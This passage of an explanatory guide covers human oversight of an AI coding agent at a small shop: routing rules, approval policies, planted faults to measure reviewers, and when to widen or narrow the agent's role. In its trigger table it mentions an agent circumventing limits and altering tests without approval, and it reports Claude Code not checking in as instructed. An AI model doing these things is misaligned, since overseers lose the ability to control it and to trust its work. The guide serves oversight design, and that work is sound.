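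The main objection in paddo's critique of Anthropic's process is that models share blind spots. All the reviewers Anthropic describes are versions of Claude, so their votes aren't independent. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of 100 bugs. An equally good reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would miss about four of those 20, but another copy of the same model might miss 15.

paddo went through five weeks of logs and found 51 cases in which a different model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. One was a refund counted twice after the connection to the payment provider timed out, which two other models found independently. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

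This is a useful warning but a rough measurement, as paddo acknowledges. The 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes, 12 of them came from one pull request, and some of the bugs may have arrived in code added after Claude's review. Claude also judged which findings were real. Since paddo didn't have Claude review the changes a second time for comparison, some of the benefit may have come just from looking again. Still, a review by a second company's model is cheap, and the shop should get one for the payment link.

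Human review is another way to catch errors that a model misses, but only if the reviewer reads carefully. Developers who approve more and comment less over the months may add very little to a second model's review. The objection therefore supports having people read a few changes carefully much better than it supports requiring their approval on every change.

Another objection is that a team stops understanding its own code. Wang recognises that review both finds problems and spreads knowledge of the codebase, but the article is mostly about finding problems. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code has caused some argument among developers. The claim fairly describes most large programs, including those that people wrote entirely by hand. Nobody needs to understand a whole program to repair one part of it, but somebody at the shop has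 to understand the payment link if refunds fail on a Saturday.

At Meta, Adams and colleagues judge that the loss of shared knowledge is worth it for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people usually review. They accept that this could change as RADAR takes on more. A team of four can avoid the loss more easily, because its developers can skip most of the help-page edits and still read all the code that moves money. Preserving shared knowledge is a reason to read that code even if the automatic reviewer finds every bug in it.

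The remaining objection concerns accountability. The Claude Code team's answer is the rule "You land it, you own it", which makes the person who merges a change responsible for its consequences. This works well when a person does the merging. If one bot opens a pull request and another approves it, the responsible person has to be whoever decided that such changes could merge automatically. The routing rules should name that person, who should be able to explain why that decision was reasonable.

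None of these objections is very strong for a change whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. All of them apply to a payment link, and the results from Meta and Vercel don't help much there because their systems leave high-risk changes to people.

### Routing three refund changes

The shop can now write rules for its own changes. In the month after the refund feature is ready, those changes might include a clearer explanation on the help page, a larger refund button on phones, and a change to how long the payment link waits before it retries.

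| Change | Rule that applies | Automatic checks | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page wording | Text on help pages, with no promise in it | Continuous integration; a model checks for promises | None |
| Refund button | Files for the refund screen | Continuous integration and an automatic code review | One developer |
| Payment retry | Files for the payment link | The same, plus a review by a second company's model | Two developers, one of whom didn't ask for the patch |

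A simple filter for help-page edits could send any edit containing a number or a currency sign to a person, but it would miss "You'll have your money by tomorrow." So a model also checks the wording, and it should send doubtful cases to the owner. A full automatic code review would be excessive for these edits, since Anthropic's costs $15 to $25 on average and an edit may be as small as a corrected comma.

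The size of a change shouldn't alone decide how it is reviewed. The retry change might be a single line, as was the change that nearly broke Anthropic's login system. An edit to the refund period might be just as small, so the shop should have a rule that names the file containing the refund period and sends changes in that file to the owner. If a pull request touches several kinds of file, the strictest rule should apply to all of it. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the stricter review by changing the payment link in a pull request that was mostly about the help page.

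GitHub can enforce much of this with a list of code owners. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a more flexible version, which is a part of Claude Ship still in public beta. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each group of files and where Claude may approve. If several rules match, the strictest applies. The shop can run it in observe mode first, to see what results the policy would give before relying on it.

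The same documentation lists ways a change can merge without a second person seeing it. For example, the author can count as one of the required people. Someone who writes code by hand at least knows what is in the patch, but when an agent writes it, the "author" may be a developer who typed one sentence and never opened the diff. The shop's rule for the refund button therefore has to require a developer other than the author. Claude's approval can also satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval, and Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the policy requires a successful review.

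Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* says teams should require a code owner's approval through branch protection. They should list people as the owners, cancel an approval when someone adds code afterwards, and turn off the option to bypass the rules.

Changes to the routing rules also need a person's approval, because one edit could remove human review from every later payment change. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a company's account of its own two-tier system, treats the script that classifies changes as high-risk for this reason. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to itself. But once somebody merges that pull request, the looser rule applies to later ones.

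The shop should therefore require the owner's approval for changes to the policy file and the list of code owners. The developer should be the code owner for the continuous integration settings and the automatic reviewer's instructions, as she already is for the tests. The agent may propose changes to any of these files, and it might detect an outdated rule before anyone else does. It must not have the owner's or the developer's GitHub login, because GitHub would then record the agent's approval as theirs.

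## Checking that the arrangement works and when to change it

When refunds go live, several of the shop's rules still depend on guesses, such as how often the agent makes a serious error and how many of those errors a reviewer catches. A few months of records can replace some of these guesses. The owner can then decide where to give the agent more or less freedom.

### What to measure

Six figures are cheap to collect, but each can improve for a bad reason.

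| Figure | What it tells the shop | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | How many merged changes the team had to undo | Faulty features that the team switched off or repaired with another patch |
| Incidents | How often a change harmed the live shop | Risk, because serious incidents are so rare that a quiet year proves little |
| Faults found late | How many errors got past every check | Faults in recent changes that nobody has discovered yet |
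| Human time per change | Whether the agent saves labour | Hours spent on later repairs, which people often forget to log |
| Waiting time | Whether reviewers are keeping up | Reviewers who got faster by reading less |
| Share of proposals rejected | How often people say no | Whether the drafts or the reviewers changed |

The figures are more informative in pairs. If waiting time falls and late faults stay level, the reviewers have probably become more efficient, but if late faults rise a month or two later, the reviewers have probably stopped reading what they review.

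A spreadsheet with one row per change is enough. Each row records the kind of change, the model that drafted it, the minutes people spent on it, the reviewer's decision and any fault found later. To compare months fairly, the shop should count only faults found within a fixed period after the merge, such as 60 days.

### Good drafts or inattentive reviewers

The developer's approval rate doesn't show how many bad patches she lets through. Suppose she approves 93 of the agent's last 100 patches and never rejects a good one. As in the formula for when a check is worthwhile, let *p* be the share of patches with a serious error and *q* the share of those she catches. Then *p* × *q* is 7%. There may have been 7 bad patches, all of which she caught, or 35, of which she caught a fifth and approved the other 28.

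To tell these cases apart, the shop can plant harmless faults and count how many she catches. Testers call this fault seeding, and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers applied the same idea to permission prompts. A small team could do it like this:

1. The owner tells everyone that some patches will contain planted faults, but not which ones.
2. Someone other than the reviewer puts a realistic fault into a copy of an ordinary patch, such as a refund that ignores the customer's discount.
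3. The copy goes on a branch that can't merge or deploy, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. The reviewer handles it like any other patch.
5. As soon as she decides, the planter reveals the fault, records whether she caught it and deletes the branch.

The planted faults should include some that reviewers caught in the past and some that the team found late. If they are all easy to catch, *q* will look too high. The team should also keep the results out of pay reviews, or people will start hunting for planted faults instead of reading the code.

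Say the developer catches 14 of 20 planted faults. That is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, a standard formula for a proportion in a small sample, gives a 95% interval of

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is 0.7, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. The result is about 48% to 85%. Catching 28 of 40 would narrow it to about 55% to 82%.

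The shop can now roughly estimate how many real errors got through, which it couldn't do from the 93% approval rate alone. If the developer rejects 7% of drafts and catches 70% of serious errors, about 7% ÷ 0.7 = 10% of drafts are bad, and three in every 100 drafts are bad ones that get past her. Across the interval for *q*, that number ranges from about one to eight. The rejection rate is also uncertain, so the real range is wider.

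A later score of 10 out of 20 could easily be bad luck, but a drop to 4 would be hard to explain that way.

### Widening a role after a clean record

If the agent's failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5%. Unless *n* is very small, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

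The bound shows which checks a clean record can justify dropping. The last column below assumes the failure rate is as high as the bound allows, and a careful reading still costs $60 and catches 70% of errors.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate supported | Skip the careful reading if an error would cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Below 5% | $1,700 |
| 300 | Below 1% | $8,600 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | $86,000 |

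After 60 clean merges, the shop can stop carefully reading changes to the refund button. An error in the payment link could cost $40,000 in double refunds, so the shop would need about 1,400 clean changes to the link before it could stop carefully reading those too. At 30 changes a year, that would take 47 years, so a person should keep reading payment changes, however well the agent has done so far.

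If a developer reviewed and corrected all 60 patches before they merged, their record reflects her work as well as the agent's. To decide whether the agent can work without her review, the shop should count a draft as clean only if she found nothing serious in it and no fault appeared later. If only 70% of failures come to light, 60 clean drafts support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ (60 × 0.7), or about 7%. Sixty near-identical edits from one runbook are closer to one case than to 60, because they would probably all fail together.

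The team should expand one of the agent's permissions at a time, and for only one kind of change. It should also keep reading a random tenth of the changes that no longer need approval. Otherwise, the record stops growing just when the agent has more room to make mistakes. Meta's RADAR checks the last 60 days of a chore's record, so a chore stays eligible only if its recent results are good.

### What restarts the count

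The 3/*n* rule assumes that the next case is like the previous ones. Three kinds of change break that assumption:

- **A new model.** It may make fewer errors on average but different ones, and the tests and reviewers' habits developed around the old model's mistakes.
- **A new kind of task.** Sixty good form fields say very little about a database migration.
- **Changed permissions.** The agent may make the same mistake as often as before, but a wrong command that failed harmlessly in the sandbox could now delete order records.

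Models change often enough that a small team might never get past its first few hundred cases with any one of them. The team can evaluate a new model faster by giving it old requests in the sandbox, including those that once produced a serious error, and comparing its patches with what the team eventually merged. Some services switch models automatically, so the team should pin the version where it can and record the version used for each code change.

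When the count restarts, people should resume reviewing any kind of change that had been exempt because of the old record. The tightest settings aren't needed everywhere, though. Edits to the help page can continue as before, because a bad edit there does little harm.

### When to narrow the role

Expanding an agent's role requires a long record of reliable work, but a single serious incident can be enough reason to reduce it. The team should write down in advance which events would trigger a reduction, because people tend to argue after an incident about whether it counts.

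| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to get around a limit, even harmlessly | Remove the access it was using and find out why the limit didn't settle the matter |
| An error moves money wrongly or damages records | Two people read every change of that kind until the team has fixed the cause |
| The agent changes an existing test without approval | Restore the test and review the agent's other recent patches |
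| A reviewer catches fewer than half of the planted faults | Send her fewer and smaller patches, and add a second reviewer for payments |
| Patches wait more than two days | Ask the agent for less work |
| Nobody can explain a merged payment change | Stop merging payment changes until somebody can |

Half of these responses deal with people rather than the agent, because a tired reviewer makes a limited role unsafe even if the agent has not gotten worse.

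Ordinary reverts need a higher threshold. If 2% of changes need reverting and the shop merges 60 a quarter, it has a 70% chance of at least one revert in any quarter. A rule that narrows the agent's role after any revert would therefore be triggered in most quarters, and people would soon ignore it. Four or more reverts would happen by chance in about 3% of quarters, so four is a sensible trigger.

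### How people extend autonomy in practice

Few people seem to count how many cases an agent has handled without error before trusting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other explanations also fit the data. Someone who has stopped approving each action has more occasion to interrupt. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been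 more trusting from the start. The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that people were paying attention. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how reliably people stop harmful actions, because nobody measured how many they failed to interrupt. Measuring that would again require planted faults.

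Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Some drop is natural, since approving every step of a long task is impractical. But the drop is worrying for a limited role because people are least involved where mistakes are hardest to see, unless they make up for it by reviewing the result.

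All of this predates Claude Code's switch to automatic review by default, so many people now give up manual approval without ever deciding to.

### An agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that adjusts its autonomy based on a developer's past decisions. The agent records what the developer approves, rejects and corrects, and how carefully she reviews. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, then scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the diff, the blast radius and earlier rejections of similar actions. In the demonstration, Hedwig acted silently when the score was above 0.90, acted but flagged the action for later inspection when it was between 0.20 and 0.90, and asked first when it was below 0.20.

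Fixed rules override the score, so no number of approvals would let Hedwig write to a folder the developer has closed. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the shop's public interfaces, without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks involving 11 write operations. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. They used another model to judge which operations each developer would want to be asked about.

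| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked twice, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes even though its instructions explicitly told it to, which is another reason to enforce important limits outside the model. Otherwise, the test shows little except that the mechanism works, because each result comes from a single run, Hedwig had a head start from its training decisions, and no real developer took part.

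Learning from approvals has a deeper problem, because people may approve changes without reading them. Hedwig's record of how carefully people review should help, but a developer who approves everything will still make it ask less often. Hedwig may also learn too fast. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, five approvals make it less likely to ask about a file, but five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. It also doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. The shop could use such a system to find prompts that waste everyone's time, but the owner should decide whether to drop them.

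### Whether limited roles save time

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed people down. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

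That result is now out of date. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and worked alongside the tool rather than leaving it to run. The result still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time an agent saves them, so the shop should log hours rather than ask people how much time they saved.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate the benefit of AI. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for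 the same reason.

In its latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task and varied the model. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A new model can evidently make a large difference, but the pilot didn't compare working with AI to working without it.

None of METR's trials compared degrees of autonomy. *(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, is the best 2026 trial that did. It had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then had to extend their own program with only the chatbot.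 The agent group had better code to build on but understood it less, and their lead mostly disappeared.

A smaller difference in autonomy may matter too. *Using Biometrics* reports a 2026 experiment by Sankaranarayanan, in which people with unrestricted use of AI built software as productively as people whose use was more structured. When both groups later had to maintain the software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. None of these trials compared an agent that only drafts with one that also merges, which is the choice the shop faces.

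Company data come from real work but can't prove that a tool caused a change in output. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, and Microsoft sells one of them, Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also caution that counting merged pull requests rewards small, frequent ones and may miss added complexity.

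Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that finished software doesn't increase as much as code does. Across 718 firms, agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. The extra review work supports widening the agent's role where review catches little, as on the help page. It also means that a limited role saves less time than you'd expect from how fast the agent drafts, so the shop should measure the hours people spend from the first request until 60 days after release, including repairs.

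The shop can run its own rough trial. For routine changes, the developer lists the tasks first, then tosses a coin for each to decide whether the agent drafts it. The list has to include every routine task that comes up, because many of METR's developers, who also listed their tasks first, left out some they didn't want to do without AI. Twenty tasks with the agent and twenty without would reveal only a large difference, but a small one wouldn't change what the shop does.

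### When supervision weakens understanding

Agents change how developers spend their time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code, and their focus had shifted towards verification. Wu and colleagues found that many developers considered supervision mentally demanding even though their overall workload had fallen. The shop shouldn't assume that an hour of review is as easy as the hour of coding it replaced.

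Developers also worry about their skills. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a risk, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. These are opinions, but experimental evidence supports the concern about skills. *Using Biometrics* cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI for unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skills test, and those who delegated everything learned least.

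Balepur and colleagues' result should concern anyone who relies on limiting an agent's role. Students in their agent group could accept or reject each edit, much as the shop's developer does, but still understood the code far less well than the chatbot group. Within the agent group, students who reviewed edits file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot group's average, while those who let edits through automatically answered 62% correctly. But each of these subgroups had only six or seven students, and those who reviewed file by file had also known more at the start. The students used GPT-4.1, an old model, and had at most 50 minutes to build the game, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals who work on the same code for years.

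If understanding fades, *q* falls too, because a reviewer who no longer knows how payments work is unlikely to notice a retry that pays twice. Knowledge of the problem also helps people direct the agent. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions by people who seemed to be novices at the task, and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or above. A model made all these ratings from transcripts. The gap in success between software professionals and other people was much smaller, so the shop should worry more about forgetting how refunds work than about forgetting how to write code.

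Consistent code may help developers understand what an agent wrote. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding, but also finds that shared team conventions give developers another way to understand code. If every call to the payment provider uses the same pattern, the developer can follow a new call without having written it.

She should also keep doing some of the work herself. Once a quarter, she could fix a small payment bug by hand and explain to the owner how the system processes a refund, from the customer's request to the bank. If she struggles, she needs time to study the payment code before she approves another change to it.
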